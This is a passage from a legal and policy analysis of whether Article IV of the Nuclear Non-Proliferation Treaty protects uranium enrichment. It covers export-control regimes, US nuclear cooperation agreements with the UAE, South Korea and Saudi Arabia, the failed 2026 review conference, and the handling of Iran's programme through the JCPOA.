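According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has long argued that Article IV does not include a right to enrich or reprocess. US officials have contradicted each other on this, but the United States helped to draft the treaty, so its open denials make it hard to find a common understanding that the right exists. The association also writes that Saudi Arabia, as a party to the NPT, can legally enrich under safeguards. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns a claim and the second a liberty. The association's view is not state practice, but it is notable because the association is so critical of Saudi enrichment.

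Iran's programme did provoke protests, but most concerned its concealed activities, its breaches of safeguards and the level to which it enriched uranium. They are therefore weak evidence of whether states would object to enrichment by a country that has hidden nothing and makes only reactor fuel.

### Restrictions on sales

The practice on the other side is mostly refusal to export. On 11 February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state without "full-scale, functioning" plants. Spring (2006), in *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, told a congressional subcommittee that this policy did not violate Article IV. Like Ford, he read Article IV as giving a qualified right but no entitlement to assistance.

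Bush's proposal applied to sellers and placed no duty on buyers, so a state that built centrifuges from its own designs would not have violated it. Refusing to sell a state equipment does not settle whether it may legally make its own, which depends on other rules. The proposal also left existing plants alone. If the United States had thought that the NPT prohibited enrichment by non-nuclear-weapon states, it would have been odd to let only those with working plants buy more equipment.

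The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting states, adopted a different rule in 2011. The group was originally meant to clarify the export rules in Article III, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Instead of dividing states into those with plants and those without, the new guidelines listed conditions that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must meet. Joyner (2011), in *Joyner on the NSG*, summarises them as follows:

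- membership of the NPT and full compliance with it
- full compliance with the buyer's safeguards agreement
- no suspicion of non-compliance on the part of the IAEA's board
- reports to the UN committee that oversees Security Council resolution 1540, which is meant to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups
- an agreement with the supplier on how the buyer will use the technology
- an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information, unless the buyer qualifies for an exception

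A supplier may still refuse a buyer that satisfies every condition, because the guidelines also call for a general "policy of restraint".

Joyner thought the new rules took the group further from the NPT than it had ever gone. He argued that making supply depend on an Additional Protocol or on compliance with safeguards unlawfully restricts the right in Article IV(1) and arguably breaches the duty of exchange in Article IV(2). Jeffrey Lewis, who published the post on his blog, wrote that he could not disagree more. The debates Lewis had followed were about whether the United States had obtained *enough* restrictions.

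In 2016 Joyner proposed a milder test that rules out only arbitrary or unreasonable restrictions. His objection is harder to defend under that test, because requiring a buyer to comply with the NPT and its safeguards agreement is hardly arbitrary. The "policy of restraint" is more vulnerable to the objection, since it sets no standard that a buyer could use to show that a refusal was unreasonable.

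The 2011 criteria help to interpret Article IV mainly because some states could satisfy them. The suppliers described circumstances in which a non-nuclear-weapon state might buy an enrichment plant, so they cannot have thought that the treaty forbids such a purchase. The criteria apply only to transfers, so they do not require a state that develops the technology at home to sign an Additional Protocol first.

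In practice, a refusal to sell can prevent a state from enriching almost as effectively as a prohibition would. Centrifuges are difficult to design, and a state without the necessary industry may never obtain them if every supplier refuses. This explains why the Non-Aligned Movement has objected to the suppliers' rules from the beginning, but a state does not lose a liberty just because no one will sell it the means to use it.

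### Have export controls changed the right?

Zhang Xinjun made the most ambitious argument from practice in his doctoral thesis at Kyoto University, *"Inalienable Right" of Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2004). He asked whether the suppliers' export controls violate Article IV and found two established camps. Bertrand Goldschmidt, Pierre Lellouche, Ryukichi Imai and others thought the controls were unlawful, while Joseph Nye and others thought they were lawful. Both camps argued from the words of the treaty, and neither could refute the other.

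Zhang traces the deadlock to American policy before the NPT. The United States at first refused to share nuclear technology even with allies, then promoted peaceful uses abroad while still trying to keep enrichment to itself. In his account, this left the scope of the treaty's obligations vague. The negotiators noticed the ambiguities and argued about clarifying them, but deliberately chose what he calls "dynamic" obligations, whose content could develop over time.

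Their content then developed through disputes. In the 1970s the Ford and Carter administrations tried to restrict sensitive technologies and quarrelled with Japan and West Germany over them. In 1978 the suppliers published the London Guidelines. Zhang argues that by 1995 the parties had agreed on what the "inalienable right" meant. His evidence is that they extended the NPT indefinitely that year, even though non-nuclear-weapon states were dissatisfied, and that the suppliers made their controls public and more transparent.

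Zhang rejects the usual account of how practice produces agreement because he finds it circular. On that account, later practice binds states because it shows that they agreed, and the evidence that they agreed is the practice itself. Zhang therefore looks beyond consent to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's idea that law has an "internal morality", whose standards include being public and clear. Transparency matters so much to Zhang's argument because a secret cartel could not create law in Fuller's sense, whereas a published set of rules might.

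The circularity is a problem, but Zhang's solution conflicts with the conclusions that the Commission adopted fourteen years later. He accepts that interpreting a dynamic obligation can create new law, so that the boundary between interpreting a treaty and amending it disappears. The Commission kept the boundary by presuming that parties intend their practice to interpret a treaty, and it found no general recognition that practice can amend one.

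The 1995 extension is also weak evidence of a common understanding about exports. Governments had several reasons to make the treaty permanent, including fear of their neighbours, and supporting the extension did not mean approving the suppliers' guidelines. The Non-Aligned Movement was still objecting to export restrictions at the review conference in 2026. Even if Zhang is right, his conclusion concerns the conditions that exporters may impose. The parties could have agreed on all those conditions without agreeing on whether a state may enrich uranium with its own machines.

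### Three bargains with the United States

American law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before companies can export reactors or fuel to another country. In each agreement, the partner must guarantee that it will not enrich or reprocess American-supplied material, or material produced with American equipment, without US consent. The guarantee does not by itself cover a plant that the partner builds alone and runs on uranium from elsewhere.

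A stricter model, the "gold standard", requires the partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to accept an Additional Protocol. According to Menton's *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026), only the agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet it, out of 26 in force. The United States has therefore usually been content to control its own exports.

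**The United Arab Emirates.** President Obama sent the UAE's agreement with the United States to Congress on 21 May 2009. The UAE promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory, in return for protection if a neighbour secured more permissive terms from the United States. Menton writes that the agreement permits revision in that case, and the consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) describes the protection as a guarantee with a consultation mechanism. A right to consultations is weaker than automatic release, so the UAE would have to negotiate its way out of the promise.

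**South Korea.** In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and the two countries' existing 123 agreement. Menton says this opened the door to both technologies. South Korea had given up both in a 1992 declaration with North Korea, in which each promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing facilities. North Korea broke that promise. The United States offered political support, which it could withdraw, and did not describe enrichment as South Korea's right under the NPT.

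**Saudi Arabia.** The US and Saudi energy ministers signed this nuclear cooperation agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August (Davenport, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, 2026). Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia also recognise Israel, a condition not in the text. On 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

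The Saudi text neither promises enrichment nor rules it out. Menton notes that it calls itself "a potential future pathway to cooperation on uranium enrichment" and does not oblige the United States to supply the technology. The two governments must first carry out a two-year study of enrichment and conversion, the step before it. Nephew (2026) reports in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* that the study must weigh proliferation risk and American interests as well as the economics.

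Nephew also reports that Saudi Arabia agreed not to enrich above 5% unless the United States consents after a separate study. This second study would consider fuel enriched to just under 20% for advanced reactors, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). Both figures exceed the 3.67% that Iran accepted in the JCPOA. The pathway to 20% described in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) would require two studies and two American decisions.

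If a plant is ever built, Saudi Arabia may gain little of the know-how. The agreement bars the transfer of "restricted data", a category in American law that covers how to produce enriched uranium. Nephew infers that any plant would have to be a "black box", with Americans keeping its workings secret from the Saudis. FDD objects that the agreement contains no terms for such an arrangement and that the parties would have to negotiate them separately.

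Two side letters remain classified, so the public text may not be the whole agreement. Davenport cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich alone or with another partner. If that report is accurate, the ten-year limit is a contractual restraint. When it ended, Saudi Arabia would return to whatever freedom it had under the NPT, and the United States would not have granted it anything.

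### Does a promise not to enrich imply a right to enrich?

The UAE could not have given up something it never had, so its 2009 promise not to enrich looks like an admission by both governments that it had been free to do so. Similarly, an employee who signs an agreement not to work for a competitor was presumably free to work there before, but the competitor did not owe her a job. The UAE's promise may be evidence of a liberty to enrich without being evidence that anyone had to provide the technology.

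Even the inference that a state had a liberty to enrich has a weakness, because agreements often repeat existing duties. The Saudi agreement forbids military use of what the United States supplies, but the NPT already barred Saudi Arabia from making nuclear weapons. A promise in a 123 agreement therefore does not prove that the partner was previously free to do the opposite. The UAE's promise is better evidence than most, because the UAE bargained for protection in return and evidently believed it was giving up something of value. But that may have been a political option rather than a legal right.

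Saudi Arabia, by contrast, insisted on retaining the full enrichment rights it believes it has under the NPT, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*. The United States, which has long denied that Article IV contains such rights, signed anyway. Neither had to abandon its reading, because the agreement regulates what the two will do and leaves open what the NPT means. The Commission excluded this sort of practical arrangement from its definition of agreement on an interpretation. The UAE's promise is not an agreement on interpretation either, because it binds the UAE to the United States and the other NPT parties did not take part in it.

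### How consistent the practice is

American policy has varied with the country concerned. In the 2000s, the Bush administration defined "enrichment-related" activities very broadly when it discussed what Iran had to suspend. At the same time, it supported South Korean research on pyroprocessing, a method of treating used fuel, and relied on a definition of reprocessing narrow enough to exclude it. It also sought full civil nuclear cooperation with India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Spring, who otherwise defended the administration's reading of Article IV, warned that this could turn a qualified right into an "innate" one.

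Governments are entitled to trust some countries more than others when they decide what to sell. But when their conduct follows their alliances, it is poor evidence for a legal interpretation, because they would presumably have acted the same way under either reading. Neither American support for South Korean enrichment nor American opposition to Iranian enrichment proves whether the inclusive or the restrictive reading is correct.

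The long operation of safeguarded plants in Europe, Japan and South America is better evidence, because governments with very different interests tolerated it and even the strictest export rules were written on the assumption that it was lawful. This practice supports a liberty to make reactor fuel under inspection. It cannot establish that a state may enrich to any level, since none of those programmes stockpiled uranium at 60% as Iran's did. It also cannot establish that states must supply the technology, a duty exporters have consistently refused to accept, or that they must tolerate a programme whose purpose they have reason to doubt.

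## Why has no court, agency or conference decided the question?

No existing body is responsible for interpreting the NPT. Many treaties name a court or tribunal to settle disputes over their wording, but the NPT has no such clause. It provides only for conferences to review how the treaty is working. A government that wants an authoritative reading of Article IV must therefore use a body created under another agreement or persuade the other parties to agree on a reading.

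### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can decide a legal dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues quote the lawyer Michael Glennon's statement of this rule in *Nuclear Collisions*, that nobody can adjudicate a state's conduct "unless the state has accepted the jurisdiction of the tribunal". States can accept it for a single case, through a clause in a treaty or by a general declaration. The NPT has no such clause. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and the one Iran made in 2023 covers only disputes about state immunity. The Court could therefore hear a case between them over Article IV only if both agreed.

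Iran sued the United States in 2018 over renewed sanctions, but it relied on a 1955 friendship treaty that had its own disputes clause. The United States then announced it was ending that treaty.

The Marshall Islands tried to bring a dispute over the NPT before the International Court of Justice in 2014, when it accused nine nuclear-armed states of failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general, and of these only Britain belonged to the NPT. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. Britain soon changed the terms of its acceptance to exclude cases related to nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons, unless the NPT's other four nuclear-weapon states also accept jurisdiction. A case about civilian enrichment might escape that exclusion, but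 Britain could argue that enrichment is related to weapons.

The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion without each state's consent. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council can ask it any legal question, and its answer carries authority but does not bind anyone. A review conference can't ask, because it is not a UN body. In December 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, so it could probably win a similar vote on Article IV. The Assembly has never asked the Court about it, so the lack of a ruling is partly its members' choice.

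Even a favourable opinion may also achieve little. In 1996 the judges answered the 1994 request and agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, which goes further than the wording of Article VI. Thirty years later the nuclear-weapon states have concluded no such negotiations.

### The IAEA

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors judges whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement. These agreements set out how inspectors account for nuclear material in an enrichment plant, but they don't cover whether the state was entitled to build the plant. The board can find that Iran concealed uranium, but not that Iran had no right under Article IV to enrich it. When the Security Council orders a state to stop enriching, it doesn't interpret the article either.

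Article XVII of the IAEA's Statute refers unsettled disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice. The Statute dates from 1956, twelve years before the NPT opened for signature, and doesn't deal with the rights in the NPT's Article IV. Iran might use Article XVII to argue that the IAEA's board had exceeded its powers, for example by demanding that Iran suspend enrichment. But the Court could decide that case on the board's powers alone, without interpreting the NPT.

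The same article allows the board, or the agency's General Conference, to request an advisory opinion with the General Assembly's authorisation, but the question must fall within the scope of the agency's activities. In 1996 the Court refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about nuclear weapons because it fell outside that organisation's work. The IAEA would have a better case, since it both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. Opponents could reply that the agency is not a party to the NPT and that its role under the treaty is to verify safeguards under Article III.

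Article 22 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets either Iran or the agency send a dispute about the agreement to an arbitral tribunal, whose decision binds both. The article excludes disputes over a finding by the agency's board that the agency cannot verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material. Arbitrators could decide whether inspectors were hampering Iran's nuclear development, which the agreement requires the agency to avoid, but not whether the United States must tolerate Iranian enrichment, because the United States is not a party.

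### What a review conference could do

A review conference is the most likely source of an answer. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision by a conference of a treaty's parties can count as their agreement on its meaning if it expresses agreement in substance, even if they adopt it by consensus without a vote. If the NPT parties adopted a sentence stating whether Article IV covers enrichment under safeguards, anyone interpreting the treaty would have to take it into account.

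The subject is already on the review conference's agenda. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the third main committee reviews how states implement the provisions on the inalienable right, and the second considers how safeguards relate to Article IV. The Acronym Institute attributes some of this overlap to Iran, which insisted on changing the committees' mandates at an earlier conference, partly so that it could raise export controls in several places.

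Under the rules, a single objecting state cannot block a decision. If every effort at consensus fails, the president must delay the vote for 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide a matter of substance, provided that it includes a majority of the states taking part.

Even a vote wouldn't produce an agreed interpretation, because the Vienna Convention requires the agreement of the parties and an outvoted state has not agreed. If the Non-Aligned Movement passed a resolution that Article IV covers enrichment, and the United States and Britain voted against it, the result would be good evidence that the parties disagree. The vote would also end the practice of working by consensus, which keeps the nuclear-weapon states from being outvoted on disarmament and Iran from being outvoted on safeguards.

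Amending the treaty is harder still. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's board. An approved amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

Conferences have sometimes reached consensus by leaving a disagreement unresolved. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* recounts that the president of the 1985 conference secured a final declaration partly by "agreeing to disagree". The president, Mohamed Shaker, had published his history of the treaty's negotiation five years earlier.

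### The sentence about fuel-cycle choices

The conferences of 2000 and 2010 came closest to addressing enrichment. Both adopted a sentence calling for "each country's choices and decisions in the field of peaceful uses" to be respected without jeopardising its cooperation agreements or its "fuel-cycle policies". The 2010 conference included it in an action plan that the parties adopted by consensus.

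Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement read the sentence as support for national enrichment. They reason that a state's fuel-cycle policy may be to enrich its own uranium, and that governments would be unlikely to promise to respect a policy they considered illegal. This is a reasonable inference about the liberty to enrich.

Supporters of the restrictive reading can answer that the sentence covers choices without saying which ones the treaty protects. Both documents also tie the right to Article III as well as to Articles I and II, so a state in breach of its safeguards agreement would have trouble relying on that right. "Each country" includes exporters, and a refusal to sell centrifuges is also a national policy, so the sentence gives little support to a claim to other states' technology.

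Neither side has tried to disown these documents. A working paper from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for the 2026 conference says that agreements from past conferences "remain valid". *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the text under negotiation in 2026 would have reaffirmed the consensus decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. The conference could therefore have succeeded and still left the same ambiguous sentence in place.

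### The drafts of 2026

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced a draft unusually early, in the second of its four weeks. In 2022, delegates first saw such a draft in the final week (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Four revisions followed the 2026 draft. *The Clock Ticks Down* and the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* show that the wording on Iran changed repeatedly.

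| Draft | Circulated | Length | Wording on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | 16 preambular and 91 operative paragraphs | Noted "grave concerns" at attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities |
| First revision | 13 May | 14 pages | Supported a diplomatic solution and asked Iran to cooperate over undeclared material; no longer mentioned the attacks on Iran |
| Second revision | 17 May | 19 preambular and 93 operative paragraphs | Kept the diplomatic solution and the request for cooperation |
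| Third revision | 20 May | 7 preambular and 45 operative paragraphs | Replaced both with a statement that Iran can never have nuclear weapons |
| Fourth revision | 22 May, at midnight | 8 pages | Kept that statement, in brackets to show that it was not agreed |

The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that most states welcomed the zero draft's support for wider access to nuclear energy. States disagreed about limits on trade. Paragraph 24 ended with a call to eliminate "undue constraints", and the United Nations transcript of the committee on peaceful uses records that Norway, like Canada, objected. Norway's delegate saw no justification for that sentence and proposed deleting it. He also wanted to reword the paragraphs on export controls so that they did not present controls as a barrier to peaceful use. China, by contrast, wanted states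 to remove "excessive and unreasonable restrictions".

Cameroon went further than China, proposing that any national or multilateral measure limiting the right "must be justified" under the treaty and undergo periodic review by the parties. This would have given the parties collective authority to judge each other's export controls, which nobody now has.

The phrase "undue constraints" had already appeared in the 2010 action plan, which called on states to eliminate "any undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty". Every government could accept that wording because it didn't identify any such constraint, and an exporter could maintain that its own controls were consistent with the treaty.

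United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) gives a machine-made transcript of an exchange about Article IV on 18 May. An earlier version of the draft preamble had said the inalienable right must be exercised in conformity with Articles I, II, III and IV. The second revision returned to the treaty's wording, which names only Articles I and II. Australia proposed ending this paragraph and the next one, on peaceful uses, with "in conformity with all the provisions of the treaty". Britain supported the proposal, and the United States supported it for the second of the two paragraphs. Japan pointed out that the 1995 conference had deliberately added Article III to the list, and that the 2010 conference had added Article IV.

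Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, answered that the president's paragraph was "the exact text" of Article IV(1) and that additions would give an "impression of conditionality". Russia's delegate said that any addition to the second paragraph would interpret the parties' obligations, and that states wanting one would have to revise the treaty. Iran objected that "all provisions" would include the duty to negotiate disarmament, which it considered unrelated to peaceful use.

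The disagreement cut across blocs. Within the Non-Aligned Movement, Cuba, South Africa and Cameroon wanted Article III restored, while the Philippines warned against reinterpreting the treaty. Germany, which wanted the longer formula in the second paragraph, agreed with Egypt about the first.

These words matter because Australia's formula would have helped those who say that a state in breach of its safeguards duties loses the right. A paragraph on breaches of the treaty raised the same issue. Russia wanted to delete it, arguing in part that it would be wrong to declare that states "accused of violating the treaty would be losing their rights". The United States, Japan, Germany and the Arab Group wanted to keep it. In these exchanges on the preamble, nobody proposed a sentence about enrichment, although Britain had earlier asked for its own reading to appear in the document.

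Reading the draft paragraph by paragraph did not work, and on 19 May the president moved the talks into private sessions. Elbahtimy explains that governments reach agreement at these conferences by trading concessions across subjects, so they are reluctant to settle any paragraph alone. According to the plenary transcript (United Nations, 2026), when the president presented the third revision on 21 May, he asked delegates to consider whether they could accept each paragraph rather than how to improve it.

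### Why the president did not table the text

By the final day, the fourth revision contained one bracketed paragraph, which *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces in full. The paragraph expressed serious concern about unresolved non-compliance with safeguards agreements, called for a prompt return to compliance, and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It did not mention enrichment or Article IV.

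Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons while it remains a party to the treaty. But the paragraph singled out Iran, and the word "never" in it could be read to apply even if Iran used its right under Article X to withdraw.

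On 22 May Viet announced that the conference was not in a position to agree, so he would not put the text to it. Doing so would have forced any objector to block the text in public. He told reporters afterwards that "no one [state] blocked consensus", as Flatoff and Kimball report, and that he had wanted to stay neutral. He acknowledged difficulties with more than one section but called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure.

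The American delegate blamed Iran and said his government had been ready to join a consensus on the final draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Kimball puts more of the responsibility on the United States, for insisting on the sentence about Iran and on leaving out any condemnation of the attacks. The United States then proposed to adopt the section on improving future conferences as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed this, and the conference president found no consensus.

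The conference therefore did not fail over the meaning of Article IV. The notable deletions Elbahtimy lists from the last draft concern nuclear sharing, North Korea, the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine and the review process. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also treats the war with Iran as the main cause, though it says another dispute might have blocked the text anyway. It argues that deadlock is almost guaranteed when governments ask a body that works by consensus to take sides in a current conflict. A ruling on enrichment would have faced the same problem in 2026, since governments would have taken it as a verdict on Iran.

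### Who benefits from having no ruling?

Governments seldom say they want a rule to stay vague, so their motives have to be inferred from their interests. Either ruling could hurt the United States. A ruling that Article IV covers enrichment would weaken its case against Iranian enrichment, while a ruling that Article IV excludes it would cast doubt on plants in allied countries and make American support for South Korea's plans awkward. Without a ruling, the United States can support enrichment in one country and oppose it in another.

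Iran's problem is different, because it could win its main legal point and still lose the case. The Court would most likely rule that a state is free to enrich for peaceful purposes under safeguards, but that others need not supply the technology. That would support Iran's reading of the treaty. But the Court could hardly apply the rule to Iran without asking whether its programme was peaceful, and Iran's opponents would produce the evidence of concealed work and of uranium enriched to 60%. After such a ruling, Iran could also no longer claim that the right has no conditions.

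Countries that already enrich under safeguards have little to gain from a ruling, because few governments challenge their plants. Exporters would risk a ruling that spelled out what the treaty's vague promise of the "fullest possible exchange" requires. The nuclear-weapon states might also worry that a court willing to interpret Article IV would next interpret Article VI, on disarmament.

The uncertainty is most likely to hurt compliant states that don't yet enrich uranium but might want to. They can't tell whether a supplier or rival that objects is legally right, and they have less bargaining power than the United States to settle the matter by private agreement. The uncertainty also hurts governments worried about proliferation. Miller and colleagues quote the safeguards expert Pierre Goldschmidt, who complains that some states "exploit ambiguity in the rules" as they pursue the capability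 to build weapons.

### Did ambiguity make the treaty possible?

One defence of the vague wording is that it allowed almost every state to join. West Germany and Japan wanted modern nuclear industries and might have stayed out of a treaty that banned enrichment. The United States would not have signed one that obliged it to supply the technology. Because the treaty did not ban enrichment or require anyone to supply the technology, all three could join, and Argentina and Brazil could later join with their existing enrichment plants. On this view, it is better to have 191 parties under inspection than a clear rule that binds far fewer.

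The reply is that the treaty had to avoid both a ban on enrichment and a duty to supply the technology, but the drafters could have done this explicitly, by writing that parties may enrich under safeguards and that nobody has to help them. Clear limits don't necessarily drive states away. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and allows each of them no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals. But that limit was easier to accept because those chemicals have few civilian uses, whereas most power reactors run on enriched uranium.

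The defence explains why negotiators in 1968 might have avoided the subject, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep the treaty vague, because the states they hoped to attract have now joined. Miller and colleagues observe that persuading a nearly universal membership that works by consensus to accept a new interpretation is "no small task". Any party can now hold up a clarification, whereas a government that disliked the text in 1968 could only refuse to join.

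## How was the dispute over Iran managed, and what happened when the arrangement failed?

Nobody could rule on Article IV, so governments dealt with Iran's enrichment through inspections, Security Council demands and negotiated limits, none of which required them to agree on whether Iran had a right to enrich. The most successful arrangement was the JCPOA of 2015, which set how much Iran could enrich and for how long. It began to break down when the United States withdrew in 2018, and by December 2026 the United States and Iran were in the tenth month of a war.

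### A suspension that Iran called voluntary

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Building the plant was not a breach, because the inspection rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran had committed breaches in its earlier work, though, such as failing to report uranium it imported from China in 1991 and its tests of centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran. The IAEA's director general set out these failures in November 2003.

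By then Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. In a joint statement in Tehran in October 2003, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment. The statement affirmed Iran's right to develop peaceful nuclear energy and described the suspension as voluntary. According to *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (Reed, 2006), Iran then intermittently broke the terms of the suspension. In a more specific agreement in November 2004, the Europeans recognised Iran's "rights under the NPT" and accepted that the suspension was "not a legal obligation". Neither text specified whether those rights included enrichment.

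This wording was enough for a pause, but the two sides wanted different things from the talks that followed. The Europeans asked for "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful and, as Langenbach recounts, urged Iran to give up enrichment in the end. Iran cited Article IV, and on 10 August 2005 it removed the IAEA's seals from its conversion plant at Isfahan, which makes the gas that centrifuges enrich.

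The agency's board responded on 24 September with a resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). The board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing a "policy of concealment" that had lasted until October 2003, and urged it to restore the suspension. But the board also recited Article IV, acknowledged Iran's good progress in correcting its breaches, and again called the suspension voluntary. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that Iran regarded a full fuel cycle as its "inalienable right". The board had objected that Iran hid nuclear work for years, so that nobody could be confident about the purpose of the rest, but it had not denied that Iran had this right.

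While only the IAEA was asking Iran to stop its fuel-cycle work, Iran had a good legal argument for refusing. Reed, who otherwise rejects Iran's case, accepts that neither the NPT nor the IAEA's Statute lets the agency order a state to stop such work.

### How the Security Council bypassed Article IV

The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. On 31 July the Council voted 14 to 1 for resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research, within a month, according to the United Nations' *Summary of UN Security Council 5500th Meeting* (2006). Reed treats this demand as binding from the start. Resolution 1737, adopted unanimously on 23 December, left little doubt that Iran was legally bound, because in it the Council *decided* that Iran "shall" suspend and imposed sanctions.

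The Council could do this without interpreting the NPT, because Iran's duty as a UN member to carry out the Council's decisions applied whatever rights Article IV preserves. Similarly, a health inspector can close a restaurant during an outbreak of food poisoning without first deciding whether the owner's licence covers the kitchen. The kitchen must close even if the licence covers it, and if the licence does not, the order takes away nothing the owner was entitled to.

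The wording of the resolutions confirms that the Council was leaving the question open. In both preambles, it recalled the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy, in words taken from Article IV. In July it acted under Article 40 of the Charter, which provides for provisional measures "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned". The Council also intended the suspension to be temporary, since it offered to lift its sanctions once Iran had complied.

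Iran argued that its programme threatened nobody and was therefore none of the Council's business. Reed answers that only the Council can determine whether there is a threat to peace, and that it did so by adopting resolution 1696. The second claim overstates what the Council did, because it expressed concern about "proliferation risks" but made no express finding of a threat to peace in either resolution. Lawyers sympathetic to Iran have relied on the lack of an express finding, though few governments accepted that it released Iran from the Council's demand.

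Iran kept enriching uranium as the Security Council passed four more resolutions between 2007 and 2010. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to nearly 20%, for a research reactor in Tehran, and by late 2013 it had installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges.

Shortly before the last of these, Brazil and Turkey tried another approach, signing a declaration with Iran in Tehran on 17 May 2010. It recalled the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy and explicitly included the "nuclear fuel cycle including enrichment activities". In return, Iran offered to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States and the other permanent members rejected the offer as too little, since Iran would keep enriching, and on 9 June the Council tightened sanctions, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. An explicit statement about enrichment was possible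 when all the signatories already agreed with it, but it did not persuade the governments that disagreed.

### What the deals of 2013 and 2015 left unsaid

In 2013 American officials told Iran, in secret talks in Oman, that they could consider a limited enrichment programme. This change of policy let negotiators move from whether Iran would enrich to how much. On 24 November Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) concluded the Joint Plan of Action in Geneva. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5% for six months and to dilute or convert its uranium enriched to 20%, and the powers eased some sanctions.

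The preamble dealt with Iran's right and with enrichment in separate sentences. The first said that a final settlement would enable Iran to "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the "relevant articles of the NPT", in conformity with its obligations. The second said that the settlement would involve a "mutually defined enrichment programme" with practical limits. Iran could read the second sentence as an application of the first, while the United States could read it as something the powers had agreed to tolerate. The phrase "fully enjoy" also suited both governments, because it could mean that others had been obstructing Iran's right, or that Iran had temporarily lost part of it through its own breaches, as Perkovich argued in 2006.

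The two governments used this freedom on the same day. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the powers had recognised their right to enrich, whatever others might say. Secretary of State John Kerry told Americans that the agreement did not recognise such a right and that the NPT did not contain one. Each presented his government's interpretation as the content of the agreement. Kerry was correct that the words "right to enrich" did not appear in it, but Rouhani could point to a sentence in which the six powers accepted an Iranian enrichment programme after seven years of demanding that it stop.

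The JCPOA followed on 14 July 2015 and kept the formula about the right to nuclear energy almost unchanged. It added that successful implementation would lead the others to treat Iran's programme "in the same manner as that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state". These were its main limits on enrichment, counted from January 2016:

| Commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
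| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or its equivalent | 15 years |
| Enrichment only at Natanz, and none at the underground site at Fordow | 15 years |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

The 3.67% enrichment cap has no basis in the NPT. It lies within the range used for power-reactor fuel, and the negotiators could have chosen a slightly different number. They also introduced several of the limits with the phrase "based on its own long-term plan", which allowed Iran to present them as its own choice. The time limits also made the restrictions easier for Iran to accept, because no Iranian government was likely to agree to permanently fewer freedoms than Brazil or Japan.

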